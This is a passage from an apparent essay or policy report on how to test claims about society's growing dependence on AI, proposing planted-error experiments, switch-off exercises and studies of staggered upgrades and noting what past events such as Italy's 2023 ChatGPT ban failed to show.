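The objection that AI fails too visibly for anyone to relax would look weaker if users' estimates of the error rate fell well below the audited rate while many errors remained. Losses that grew faster than the missing output would count against the objection that dependence is not leverage, especially if they occurred at firms whose own supplier was working normally. The comparison with electricity would look weaker if a firm or profession suffered a bad failure, said it had learned, and was no better prepared a year later.

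Some striking results would be weak evidence for either side. A costly outage would show that people depend on AI, but not that calm made them more exposed. A survey in which most users say they distrust AI would not show whether they check it. A sharp drop in output on the first morning of a switch-off exercise could come from missing passwords and out-of-date manuals.

Within two years, researchers could run the planted-error experiments, varying the stated and true error rates, and measure how often different suppliers' models make the same errors. Both need only money and willing employers. Studies of staggered upgrades could also produce results in that time, since suppliers release new models every few months. Researchers could run a first switch-off exercise and repeat it after one and two years, which would be enough to detect a steep loss of fallback capacity but not a slow one.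 The Bank of England's findings in summer 2027 should show how firms expect to cope without a cloud provider, and perhaps how many have tried doing so.

Steps 4 and 6 can't be scheduled, because they need a serious failure. Researchers can only prepare for one by measuring checking, fallback capacity and perceived risk beforehand in firms that might be hit. They learned little about dependence from Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, partly because nobody had taken those measurements. A comparison across decades and countries, like the one in finance, is much further off. It would need many AI crises, and its results would come too late to be of much use to the people who lived through them.
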